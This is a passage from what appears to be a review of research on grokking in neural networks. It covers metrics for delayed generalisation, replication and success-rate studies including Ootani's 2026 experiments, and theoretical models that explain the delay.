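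With no information about the held-out answers, a network would minimize its expected loss by giving all 97 possible answers equal probability, for a loss of ln 97, or about 4.6. During the flat stretch, the loss keeps rising while accuracy stays at chance, which suggests that the network is becoming more confident in wrong answers.

But loss can rise even while a network gradually improves, because a few very confident errors can dominate the average. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on each of two questions, and later gives it 0.5 on one and 0.001 on the other. The average loss rises from 2.3 to 3.8, although the average probability of the correct answer more than doubles. Power and colleagues published accuracy and loss but not this probability, so readers cannot check whether it started to rise before accuracy did. Researchers have also looked for hidden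 progress inside the networks.

The case that accuracy exaggerates how suddenly networks generalise is stronger. Pracher and colleagues define an example's margin as the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so the network answers correctly when the margin is above zero. In their theory, the features that the network needs grow smoothly, and each held-out example's margin passes zero at its own level of feature strength. If those levels are close together, most answers become correct at nearly the same time. For instance, if the features grow at a constant rate over 100,000 steps and every example needs between 50% and 55% of their final strength, accuracy rises from its lowest to its highest value in 5,000 steps.

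A sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the network. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* checked for this problem by measuring how much more probability a model assigned to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For most kinds of grammar, this continuous measure rose over the same period as accuracy. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not show when each kind improved, so an average over many skills can hide a change in one of them.

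### Measuring delay and sharpness

The usual measure of delay, the time between two threshold crossings, says nothing about how quickly accuracy rose in between. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, proposed fitting the same S-shaped function to both accuracy curves:

accuracy at time *t* = *a* · erf(*s*(*t* − *t**)) + *b*.

Here *t** is the midpoint of the rise and *s* is its sharpness. The constants *a* and *b* set the height of the curve, so it can start at chance accuracy. If accuracy goes from 0 to 100% and *s* is 0.001 per step, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 1,800 steps. The relative delay is the held-out midpoint divided by the training midpoint, minus one. If the training midpoint is at step 400 and the held-out midpoint is at step 20,000, the relative delay is 49. The relative sharpness is the held-out value of *s* divided by the training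 value.

The group, which included Levi and the researchers who had earlier lengthened delays with random bits, tried this on Levi's linear model and on a small network learning parity with added random bits. In both cases, longer relative delays went with gentler rises, as measured by relative sharpness and by the steepest slope of the held-out curve. A logarithmic axis can hide this, because a rise lasting 1,800 steps around step 2,000 looks as steep as one lasting 18,000 steps around step 20,000.

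Fitting a curve uses all the points near the rise, so it is less sensitive to noise than a single threshold crossing, and researchers can tell from a poor fit that the measure is unsuitable. But the fitted curve is symmetrical, and real rises may not be. The method must also be extended to handle runs where training accuracy jumps almost immediately, and it cannot correct for the choice of accuracy as the metric because it fits only accuracy.

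Thresholds are still useful if researchers fix them in advance and try more than one. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires at least 98% test accuracy at three consecutive checks, because accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly at high learning rates. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that the exponents in its formula for the time to grok changed little with the threshold. It also applies a method from survival analysis to all 356 runs, which counts the 59 that had not generalised when training stopped as needing longer than the time allowed, without assigning them a finishing time.

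Measurements taken when a network crosses the accuracy threshold can also mislead. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of networks' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use to represent the numbers. Two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 at the crossing. After much longer training, the ranks were about 42 and 12, so measuring only at the crossing would have missed nearly all of the difference.

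No single continuous measure is enough, because each can change for reasons unrelated to learning the rule. A paper on grokking should therefore report at least these three, along with accuracy, on both training and held-out examples.

| Quantity | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Can reveal worsening or improvement while accuracy is flat | A few confident errors can dominate it |
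| Average probability of the correct answer | Shows partial progress and has a known chance level | Rises when the network merely becomes more confident in answers it already gets right |
| Spread of margins across examples | Shows whether many answers are about to become correct together | Margins widen or shrink if the network scales all its scores up or down |

The paper should also give the steps at which accuracy first reaches several levels, such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and plot the curves on both linear and logarithmic axes. Readers could then work out how long the delay and the rise each last.

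## Independent replications and rates over many runs

Repeating the experiment, unlike improving the metric, can settle whether Power and colleagues showed a rare lucky run. If they had, most people who repeated it would have failed or succeeded only after many tries. Many groups have now repeated the experiment, and a few have published the outcome of every run.

### Repeating the basic experiment

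In the student report *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) ran OpenAI's published code on addition modulo 97. With 45% or 60% of the table in training, held-out accuracy clearly lagged training accuracy, and the network took around 6,000 passes through the data to generalise. With 75% or 90%, the two rose almost together. They also tried a second public implementation with a simpler input format and a one-layer transformer. Trained on 30% of the table, it reached 100% training accuracy after about 200 steps, while held-out accuracy rose sharply at around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. With 15% of the table, held-out accuracy never improved in 25,000 passes. These results fit Power and colleagues' account, in which the delay fades as the training fraction grows.

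Replications with new code are worth more than reruns of the original code, which would repeat any bug in it. One such replication is a side experiment in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies how wrong labels change the geometry of a network's internal activity. The team trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 and 113, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. For every run, they compared the network while it had at least 99% training accuracy and under 50% test accuracy with the same network after test accuracy had reached 90%. They report this comparison for all twelve runs, so every run must have passed through both states. Their list of computing resources also shows twelve grokking jobs, which suggests that they discarded none. They do not report how long test accuracy lagged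 behind training accuracy.

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, started from 241 articles that cited the original paper and mentioned grokking in the title or abstract, and kept 45. Their tables list 19 works on modular addition, including the original, and show that researchers have studied grokking in MLPs even more often than in transformers. The survey shows how widely people have studied the effect, but it can't provide a success rate, because someone who looked for grokking and saw nothing is less likely to write a paper with the word in its title. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (2024) calls grokking a "well-replicated phenomenon". This is a fair description of how many groups have seen it, but it doesn't show how many runs each group needed.

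### Attempts that found no grokking

Hu and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an MLP and with an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time. Neither showed grokking at any of the three training fractions they tried. They suggested that the lack of weight decay might be the reason.

Their curves suggest a simpler reason why the MLP showed no delay. Its training accuracy had not reached 100% after 20,000 steps, so it had not yet memorised its examples and could not show a delay after doing so. Its held-out accuracy rose along with its training accuracy. For the LSTM, they chose a size at which both accuracies became fairly high, which may have favoured a network that generalised without a delay.

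Other teams' MLPs have generalised late, sometimes without weight decay. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, MLPs trained to minimise squared error on addition modulo 97 reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,700 without weight decay and about step 13,400 with weight decay of 0.1. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only one of five seeds generalised within 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but all five did at 0.003 and at 0.01. An MLP's failure to generalise in one configuration is therefore weak evidence about MLPs in general.

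Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight works that found weight decay unnecessary for generalisation and three that found it necessary. Both groups may be right about their own experiments, since whether weight decay is needed depends on the optimiser, the training budget and whether rounding errors in the softmax stop learning before the model generalises.

### Counting every run

A few recent studies have trained many networks at fixed settings and reported all the outcomes. The table includes two such studies and one sweep over many settings.

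| Study | Network and task | Share of table in training | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* | Transformer, addition modulo 97 | 30% | 29 of 30 |
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* | MLP, three tables | 35% | 45 of 45 |
| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe* | Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 25% | 0 of 16 |
| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe* | Same | 30% | 11 of 16 |
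| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe* | Same | 40% | 16 of 16 |
| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe* | Same, with random answers | 30% | 0 of 16 |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* | MLPs, addition and division, many settings | 30 to 97% | 297 of 356 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against selective reporting. All 30 transformers fitted their training data within 250 steps. The 29 that generalised reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000, so each took at least 26 times as long to generalise as to memorise. If such runs succeeded only half the time, the chance of at least 29 successes in 30 would be about 3 in 100 million.

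The row with random answers is the full negative control that the experiments with partly corrupted tables lacked. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* gave every pair of numbers a random answer and kept the same split as in the 30% runs. All 16 networks memorised their examples, but after 40,000 passes their average held-out accuracy was 0.90%, against 0.88% for guessing. The slowest successful run with true answers passed 50% accuracy after 37,838 passes, so the control ran long enough for a fair comparison. The late rise in accuracy therefore depended on there being a rule to learn and did not come from a fault in the scoring.

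The registered plan called for a control in which a fixed shuffle would replace each of the 113 possible answers with another. The researchers realised that this would still leave a rule to learn, because a network could add the numbers and then look up the replacement. They used independent random answers instead and disclosed the change.

In the same study, grokking occurred more often at larger training fractions. But each fraction was tested on only one split of the table, so the difference between 0 of 16 and 16 of 16 could be due partly to which examples landed in training. The researchers note this and do not claim that the fraction had an effect.

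Other evidence supports the direction of that effect, but its size varies between studies. Power and colleagues' result implied that cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% multiplied the time to generalise by between five and eight. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* gives a formula in which the time is proportional to the fraction raised to the power −2.04, so the same cut would multiply it by only about 1.45. The two studies used different networks and tasks. The formula also comes from runs with 30 to 97% of the table, while Power and colleagues measured close to the smallest amount of data that worked. The strength of the effect near that minimum may therefore not predict its size with more data.

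### Runs that stopped too early

If a run has not generalised by the time training ends, statisticians call it censored, because it might have generalised with more time. Grok rates therefore depend on the training budget.

In the 30% condition of *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, the eleven successful networks crossed 50% accuracy after between 28,861 and 37,838 passes. If the researchers had stopped at 28,000 passes, they would have reported 0 successes out of 16. They suspect that some of the other five networks would have generalised with more time, but they did not extend those runs because their plan ruled out choosing which runs to continue after seeing the results.

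The one transformer that failed to generalise in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* was also trained only to step 25,000, not long after the slowest success. Six other networks, with weaker weight decay, had memorised their examples but not generalised by then. With a weight decay of 1.0, the successful networks generalised at about step 11,900 on average. If the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay, as many sweeps suggest, networks with a weight decay of 0.3 would need about 40,000 steps and those with 0.1 about 119,000, so neither group would be expected to generalise within 25,000 steps.

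*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* proposes that networks with weight decay below about 1.0 cannot generalise however long they train, which is a stronger conclusion than its data support. Some of its networks did generalise at a weight decay of 0.1, and training stopped at 150,000 steps for those that didn't, so the boundary could simply reflect the limit on training time. The 356 runs in the table also exclude 28 that diverged, mostly at high learning rates with weak decay. Counting those as failures lowers the overall success rate from 83% to 77%.

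### How late is late enough?

Most of these counts include any run that reached high held-out accuracy, however short the delay between memorising and generalising. Among the 297 successful runs in the sweep, that delay ranged from 100 steps to over 100,000, and it was trivial in six of the 20 that the researcher chose for closer study. The 83% is therefore a rate of generalisation, and the rate of grokking must be lower.

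Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, used a criterion that does measure delay. They recorded when a network came within 5% of its best training accuracy and when it came within 5% of its best test accuracy. They counted a run as grokking only if reaching the second point took more than twice as long as reaching the first.

By that standard, the transformers in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* grok easily, but its MLPs do not. On addition modulo 97, the MLPs fitted their training data at about step 9,100 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600. This delay of about 3,500 steps is repeatable, but short compared with the time they took to memorise the data. The "45 of 45" figure alone does not show how short the delay is.

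Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks on 70% of the addition table modulo 113 and multiplied the starting weights by different factors. In curves averaged over ten seeds, networks with factors above about 0.4 grokked, and those with smaller factors learned steadily. The result reproduces late generalisation over several seeds, but it also supports the critics' point that whether it appears can depend on the choice of starting weights.

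### The July 2026 study of a tiny transformer

The definition of grokking matters most for Ootani's July 2026 study, which has the most repeated runs at a single setting. He took a transformer with 11,856 parameters, already trained on a small amount of web text but too weak to produce coherent sentences, and trained it on arithmetic written as text, with answers from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same weights, and the seed determined how the data was split and the order of the examples.

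He first varied coverage, his term for the share of possible inputs that the network was trained on. On tasks such as *ab* + *cd*, with four digits as inputs and 10,000 possible combinations, the success rate rose steeply over a narrow range of coverage. Modulo 7, none of three runs succeeded at 5% coverage and all three did at 10%. Modulo 10, none of five succeeded at 10% and all five did at 40%. Changing the formula to (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) made little difference. At 20% coverage modulo 10, four of ten runs succeeded with the first formula and three of ten with the second. Modulo 8, all ten runs succeeded with each formula at the same coverage.

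Ootani concluded that the coverage a network needs depends mainly on the number of possible answers. The pattern is less regular at low coverage. On a three-digit task with 30% coverage, all ten runs succeeded modulo 6 and none did modulo 5, although modulo 5 has fewer possible answers. He suggests that moduli that divide 10 give the inputs extra structure.

Next he varied the weight decay for addition modulo 10. The success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

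**The effect of rounding.** One experiment in the study changed only the number of processor threads, the parallel streams that share a calculation. Computers round after each addition, so changing the number of threads can alter the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result. Ootani trained 300 networks with one thread and again with four, keeping the seed the same within each pair. The outcome changed for 49 of the 300 seeds, of which 28 succeeded only with four threads and 21 only with one. One network's best accuracy went from 80% to zero, and another's from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 percentage points in favour of one thread to 7 in favour of four.

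Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed whether 19 of 100 seeds succeeded, but the total number of successes again stayed almost the same. The number of seeds that changed outcome depends somewhat on the success threshold. With thresholds from 60% to 80%, it ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread experiment and from 8 to 23 in the GPU experiment.

The seed still affected the result. If the two results for each seed had been unrelated, about 115 of the 300 pairs in the thread experiment would have disagreed, more than twice the actual number. In the GPU experiment, unrelated results would have produced about 25 disagreements, not far from the actual 19. Near the edge of success, a single run's outcome can depend on rounding, so repeating it with the same seed on another machine is not a reliable check. The success rate over many seeds is much more stable.

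Ootani almost published three striking results from his early runs that did not hold up. In one, running on a GPU seemed to suppress grokking. In another, success fell from 95% to 55% when he changed the thread count. Both effects disappeared when he compared many paired seeds. The third was a "wall", a task that the network seemed unable to learn because it failed in all ten runs at about 8% coverage. The same network learned the task almost perfectly at 40% coverage. Pairing seeds would not have exposed this mistake, because the failures at 8% were consistent.

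Ootani's criterion was a best held-out accuracy of at least 70%. It did not require a network to memorise the training data first, and his networks mostly didn't. In his example curves, training and held-out loss both stayed at chance level for several hundred passes and then fell together. Training accuracy led held-out accuracy by at most a few tenths during the rise, so the networks learned late but showed little of the gap that defines grokking. The study therefore shows how often these networks generalise and how easily the result flips, but it provides little evidence about delayed generalisation.

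The 70% threshold has other problems. Training on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10 leaves only 20 for testing, so each answer is worth five percentage points. A network whose true accuracy is 55% has a 13% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 right in any single check, and the study used the best check, which makes a lucky pass more likely. Unless the split kept mirrored pairs such as 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 together, a network could also pass by memorizing the training sums and ignoring the order of the numbers.

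One of the study's own experiments shows that memorisation can be enough to pass the test. Ootani trained one small network to multiply and another to add, then chained them to compute *ab* + *cd* modulo 10. With 160 examples in total, the chain passed the threshold in all ten runs, while a single network trained on 160 examples of the whole task never did. But in one of those runs, the chain got 97% right when the adding network had seen the final addition in training and only 10% right when it had not. The chain passed in that run because the adding network had memorised most of its small addition table.

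### The September 2026 study at three sizes

Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, tested whether patterns found in tiny networks hold in larger ones. He wrote down his predictions and criteria before the new runs, then trained 360 networks from scratch with about 12,000, 1 million or 50 million parameters. The tasks were still tables with 100 entries. He tightened the definition of success to require at least 70% test accuracy at two consecutive checks within 15,000 passes.

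The first experiment hid whole rows of the addition table modulo 10. If a network never sees a symbol as the first number in a sum, it has to guess what the symbol means there. Ootani could therefore calculate the highest average score that the training data allowed on a 30-item test. With one row hidden, 20 answers can be worked out and ten are mostly guesswork, so the highest average is 71%. A true average above that would suggest a leak in the data or an error in the calculation.

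He compared each network's final accuracy with its ceiling, and in 144 tests none exceeded it significantly. The last column of the table gives the score needed for significance, calculated from the binomial formula with the strict threshold that 144 tests require.

| Rows hidden | Ceiling | Successes out of 12 (12,000 / 1 million / 50 million parameters) | Correct answers out of 30 needed for a significant breach |
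|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 / 12 / 12 | Impossible |
| 1 | 71% | 2 / 3 / 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 43% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 23 |
| 3 | 14% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 13 |

The absence of a breach in 144 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in 36 of them the ceiling was 100% and no network could have exceeded it. In the other 108, only a large excess would have counted as a breach. One of the smallest networks met the 70% success criterion with two rows hidden, when the ceiling was 43%. It may have guessed well, or it may have treated each symbol as having the same meaning in both positions, which would reveal more than the calculation allowed for. The tests still make a large leak unlikely.

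Ootani also correctly predicted that success rates would fall as the ceiling fell. But the 70% criterion made this almost certain, because networks with ceilings of 43% and 14% should rarely reach it. He had expected larger networks to fall further short of the ceiling, but found no sign of this.

When Ootani used each network's best accuracy instead of its final accuracy, four false breaches appeared, all with three rows hidden. They came from scoring each network many times on a small test. The best of about 150 scores on a 30-item test can easily be more than twice the true accuracy, as it can for a network that only guesses. His July study had used best accuracy throughout.

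In the second experiment, Ootani gave each symbol one meaning as the first number in a sum and, in some tables, another meaning as the second. He measured the conflict between the two sets of meanings by the fewest swaps needed to turn one into the other, and used tables with 0, 4 and 8 swaps. He predicted that more conflict would mean later generalisation at every network size, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. The correlations were 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84, from the smallest networks to the largest.

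| Swaps | Successes out of 12, 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

This confirms a prediction about timing across a range of sizes, which would be hard to produce by selective reporting. However, most of the correlation comes from the difference between no conflict and some conflict. The smallest networks did about equally well with four and eight swaps, and the largest failed at both. Giving a symbol two meanings also removes much of the symmetry between *x*, *y* and *y*, *x*, so part of the effect may be Power and colleagues' earlier finding that symmetric operations need less data. Ootani timed each network from the start of training, so a later success does not necessarily mean a longer delay after memorising.

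Larger networks performed worse under the conflict, but this may have been only because the settings suited small networks. Ootani tested this with 44 more preregistered runs at 50 million parameters. With four swaps, lower learning rates produced one success in 12 runs and none in 12, and training for three times as long produced one in 12. At the lower learning rates, the networks fit their training data, so they had memorised without generalising.

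Ootani's third prediction was that success would follow an inverted U, peaking at a middle strength of weight decay, as it had in July. This prediction failed. At a strength of 0.01, success fell with size, from 10 of the 12 smallest networks to 8 of the 12 middle-sized ones and 1 of the 12 largest. At 0.1 and 0.3, all 12 networks succeeded at every size. The decline at high strengths did not appear even in the 12,000-parameter networks where he had first reported it. He concluded that the inverted U was specific to the earlier set-up, in which the network had already trained on text, and was not a general law of the task.

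That conclusion may go too far. The July paper reported the collapse at a decay strength of 1.0, but the September runs went no higher than 0.3. Strong decay has also stopped other teams' networks from fitting their training data, so success might well have fallen at 1.0 here too. Even so, a preregistered prediction failed and Ootani reported the failure.

The same author wrote both studies. They use one family of transformers, answers modulo 10 or less, and tasks small enough to list every possible input. The tasks did not grow when the networks were made about 4,000 times larger, so the results don't show what happens when there are too many inputs to list or the ceiling can't be calculated.

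### What replication rules out

Grokking occurred in 29 of 30 runs in one set and in all 16 in another. Several teams got late generalisation with their own code, and one got it in all 12 runs of a side experiment. These results rule out the claim that grokking on modular arithmetic at the usual settings appears only because researchers hid their failed runs.

A milder form of the selective-reporting objection still holds, because replicators rarely choose their settings from scratch. The transformers that grokked 29 times in 30 followed the design of an earlier grokking study, with the same strong weight decay and a similarly small share of the table used for training. Hu and colleagues started from public code for producing grokking. The high success rates therefore partly reflect earlier searches by others for settings that work, and nobody has counted how many settings those searches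 discarded. Researchers who write papers about grokking also need networks that grok, even if they have no stake in the first paper.

To estimate how common grokking is, a team would have to draw settings at random from the ranges people use when they aren't studying grokking, fix a minimum delay in advance, and train long enough to tell whether nearly every run groks. The 384-configuration sweep came closest, but its author chose the ranges for a study of grokking and did not require a minimum delay.

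## Proofs and solvable models

Repeated runs can show that grokking is reliable at the settings people chose to repeat. A mathematical proof reduces the doubt about selective reporting further. If delayed generalization follows from stated assumptions, it happens in every run that meets them, or in nearly every run when the data are random, so there are few if any failed runs to hide. A theorist can still search for assumptions that produce grokking and publish only those, but readers can see the assumptions and judge how closely they match a real experiment.

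### Fixed features and learned features

Most of the proofs rely on a distinction between the lazy and rich regimes of training, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so each movement changes the output in proportion to the output's initial sensitivity to that weight. These sensitivities act as fixed features of the input, and the network only learns how to combine them, as in linear regression. In the rich regime, the features also adapt to the task.

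A large network has so many random features that it can usually fit its training examples by combining them. Whether it also generalises to new examples depends on how well those features suit the task. If they suit it badly, a network that starts out lazy and becomes rich later could fit early and generalise late. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses such a sequence, in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts more slowly towards the rich one.

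### Large starting weights and weak weight decay

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a network can switch sharply from one kind of solution to the other. For classification with two classes, they assumed the following:

- Multiplying every weight by a number *c* multiplies the output by *c*^*L*, for some fixed *L*, and the output varies smoothly with the weights.
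- The starting weights are a fixed pattern multiplied by a large number α, and the network's output starts at zero.
- The weight decay *w* is positive but small, and falls as a power of α.
- Some combination of the initial features separates the two classes in the training data.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Weight decay shrinks the starting pattern, so after time *t* its size is about αe^(−*wt*). While the pattern is large, it amplifies small changes. If *L* is 2 and the size is 100, the amplification is 100², so a shift of one part in 10,000 can change an output by about 1. The network can therefore fit the training data while its features stay almost the same. Once the size has fallen to about 1, the amplification is gone and the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data. Setting αe^(−*wt*) equal to 1 gives the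 time of the switch:

*t* = ln α / *w*, or ln α / (*hw*) steps at a learning rate of *h*.

In the limit of very large α, the network at 90% of this time still classifies exactly like the linear model on its initial features that has the widest margin between the classes. At some point before 110% of this time, its weights come close to meeting the first-order conditions for the widest margin that the whole network can achieve. The same holds for 99% and 101%, so the switch is short compared with the wait before it. According to the formula, making the starting weights ten times larger adds only 2.3/(*hw*) steps, while making the decay ten times weaker makes the whole wait ten times longer.

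The general theorem does not guarantee that the first solution fails on held-out data or that the second succeeds, because both depend on the data. Lyu and colleagues therefore also worked through specific cases. In one, a model had to complete an ordinary 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. They proved that in the early phase the model fills each missing entry with zero, unless the mirror-image entry was in the training data. The later solution favours simple tables, and a multiplication table is very simple because every row is a multiple of the same row.

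The experiment used an α of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For these values, the formula predicts that test loss will drop after about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped sharply after about a million. The prediction is too low by a factor of roughly four, a reasonable error for a formula that is exact only as α grows without limit. The guarantee that the model eventually recovers the table is looser. It requires on the order of *d* ln² *d* known entries for a table with *d* rows, or about 2,000 here if the unstated constant is 1, but the experiment used about 470.

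The theory also predicts the reverse of grokking. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that spreads its weight over many inputs early in training and concentrates it on a few later. When the label depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, the classifier fitted its 256 training examples quickly and generalised much later. They then made data that suited the early, spread-out solution. With 32 training examples, test accuracy first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% after much more training. They called this "misgrokking". It is useful evidence because a theory adjusted only to reproduce the familiar grokking curve would not be expected to predict it.

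The evidence for modular addition is experimental. A two-layer network with ordinary starting weights, trained by plain gradient descent on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, fitted its training data within a million steps, but its accuracy on the rest was still close to chance. It generalised at around 10 million steps, about twice the 1/(*hw*) time scale seen in the weight decay sweeps. The network used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, so the theorem's smoothness assumption does not strictly hold.

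Without weight decay, the same kind of network still generalised, but held-out accuracy rose gradually between training times of about 10^100 and 10^10,000. The team could reach such times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Power and colleagues' headline run, also without weight decay, generalised within a million steps, so it probably depended on something this theory leaves out.

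### Late feature learning without weight decay

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a Harvard team found a delay in generalisation that needs neither weight decay nor an unusual optimiser. Its main example was a two-layer network that learned a quadratic function of *D* inputs. The network's initial features represented linear functions strongly and quadratic ones weakly. If those features stayed fixed, the network would need on the order of *D*² examples to learn the target, but a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of *D*. If *D* is 100, a training set of 1,000 would be too small for the fixed features but large enough for learned ones.

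The researchers split the test error into parts to find the source of the delay. Early in training, the network fitted a linear function to the quadratic target, which lowered the training loss and raised the test loss. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 passes through the data, its features began to align with the target and the test loss fell. The weights grew overall during training, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' StableMax network. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and late generalisation as unclear.

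The team could lengthen or remove the delay in two ways. The first was to multiply the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier, which lengthened the delay, while a small enough one removed it. The second was to change how well the initial features suited the task. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same random inputs and replaced the labels with patterns that the initial features represented more and more weakly. Training and test loss fell together with the strongest pattern, the network grokked with the 70th, and it never generalised with the 100th.

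Their modular addition example is less convincing. A small network without weight decay fitted the training data after about 2,000 passes and generalised after 3,000 to 4,000, which is a modest gap. They also used 90% of the addition table for training, with moduli such as 23. If they split the table at random, about nine in ten of the held-out sums also appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped.

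They had more success changing the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW. Scaling down its output removed the delay. Strong weight decay also removed it, and scaling the output up brought it back. But the transformer stopped behaving like a linear model early in training, well before it generalised. They concluded that the change from lazy to rich training was sufficient but not necessary for late generalisation.

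### When features change too early

*Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* found the same problem in networks that classify images. Their features, measured by the neural tangent kernel (a summary of the sensitivities that define the lazy regime), changed well before test performance rose. If grokking began whenever a network stopped being lazy, these networks should have generalised sooner. The geometry of their internal representations did change at the same time as test performance, and began to separate the classes much more efficiently. Networks that generalised without a delay showed no such sharp change.

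The objection counts against a simple version of the theory, in which any large change in the features leads to generalisation. It counts less against the Harvard team's quadratic example, where the test loss falls when the features line up with the target. Features can change a great deal without becoming more useful. But a theory that depends on useful change is harder to test on images, because nobody knows in advance which features the network should learn.

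Other measurements differ on how closely internal reorganisation coincides with generalisation. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), a network's internal geometry reorganised quickly around the time it generalised on modular addition. In networks that the researchers pushed towards simpler representations, the geometry was halfway through its collapse by about step 2,300, but the networks grokked at about step 6,800. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* reports that, in one set of runs, representations of held-out examples began to group by answer thousands of passes before accuracy jumped. None of the study's 95 runs generalised before its representations had started to change.

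Pracher and colleagues offer one explanation for why a network's features keep changing after it has fitted its training labels. With squared loss and weight decay, a small error remains even when every training answer is correct. They proved that the network leaves the largest fraction unfitted in the parts of the target that its initial features represent weakly. This error then strengthens the features that the network lacks.

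### A weak signal among irrelevant features

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) studies a model simple enough to give formulas for the delay. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label multiplied by a small number *s*, the signal strength. The other *d* inputs, the nuisance features, are random numbers unrelated to the label. The core feature alone always gives the right answer, but its values are small. The nuisance features are larger, and in a finite training set they partly match the labels by chance.

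The model multiplies the core feature by two weights, *u* and *v*, and each nuisance feature by one. Its output is therefore *c* times the label, where *c* = *suv*, plus a contribution from the nuisance features. Training adjusts the nuisance weights quickly. The core contribution *c* grows slowly because its input is small and because each of *u* and *v* grows in proportion to the other. If *r* is the number of nuisance features per training example, the nuisance features soon cancel about a fraction *r* of the error that would otherwise drive the core. Without weight decay, *c* then grows at the rate

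2*s*(1 − *r*)*c*(1 − *c*),

so the time it takes to rise from *c*₀ to *c*₁ is

ln[*c*₁(1 − *c*₀) / (*c*₀(1 − *c*₁))] / (2*s*(1 − *r*)).

Gning and Dohmatob ran experiments with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, so *r* was 0.9. If *c* starts at 0.1, their formulas allow training accuracy to reach about 99.96% almost at once, while held-out accuracy is only about 51% after the nuisance weights have settled. *c* has to rise to 0.83 for held-out accuracy to reach 95%. The table uses their formulas to show how each ingredient changes the wait at a learning rate of 0.5.

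| Signal strength | Nuisance features per example | Starting value of *c* | Weight decay | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 380 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 540 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 6,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 5,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Never |

Weight decay lengthens the delay in this model because it lowers the level that *c* eventually reaches, from 1 to 1 − *w*/(*s*(1 − *r*)). With weight decay of 0.0001, that level is 0.9, just above the required 0.83. At 0.001 it is zero. Measured times agreed with the predictions for several signal strengths and amounts of weight decay, in both simulated gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent.

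Even within this one model, a plateau in held-out accuracy can have different causes, and the accuracy curves alone can't distinguish them while it lasts. When the number of nuisance features is well below the number of examples, held-out accuracy stays low because *c* is still small. When the two numbers are nearly equal, the nuisance weights become so large that they outweigh the core even after *c* has almost reached 1, so accuracy stays low until they shrink too. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, the formula for this second delay gives about 2.2 times the basic time scale, 1/(2*s*(1 − *r*)). The held-out curve can also be flat because weight decay is too strong for the model ever to reach the target.

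### Grokking without a neural network

Late generalisation also occurs in models without layers of neurons. The simplest of these is Levi and colleagues' linear student, whose late jump came from the accuracy threshold. Miller and colleagues, who lengthened delays by adding random bits, also found it in Gaussian processes. These models predict a new answer from known examples, giving more influence to those with similar inputs. Training adjusts a few settings, such as how quickly that influence falls as inputs become less similar.

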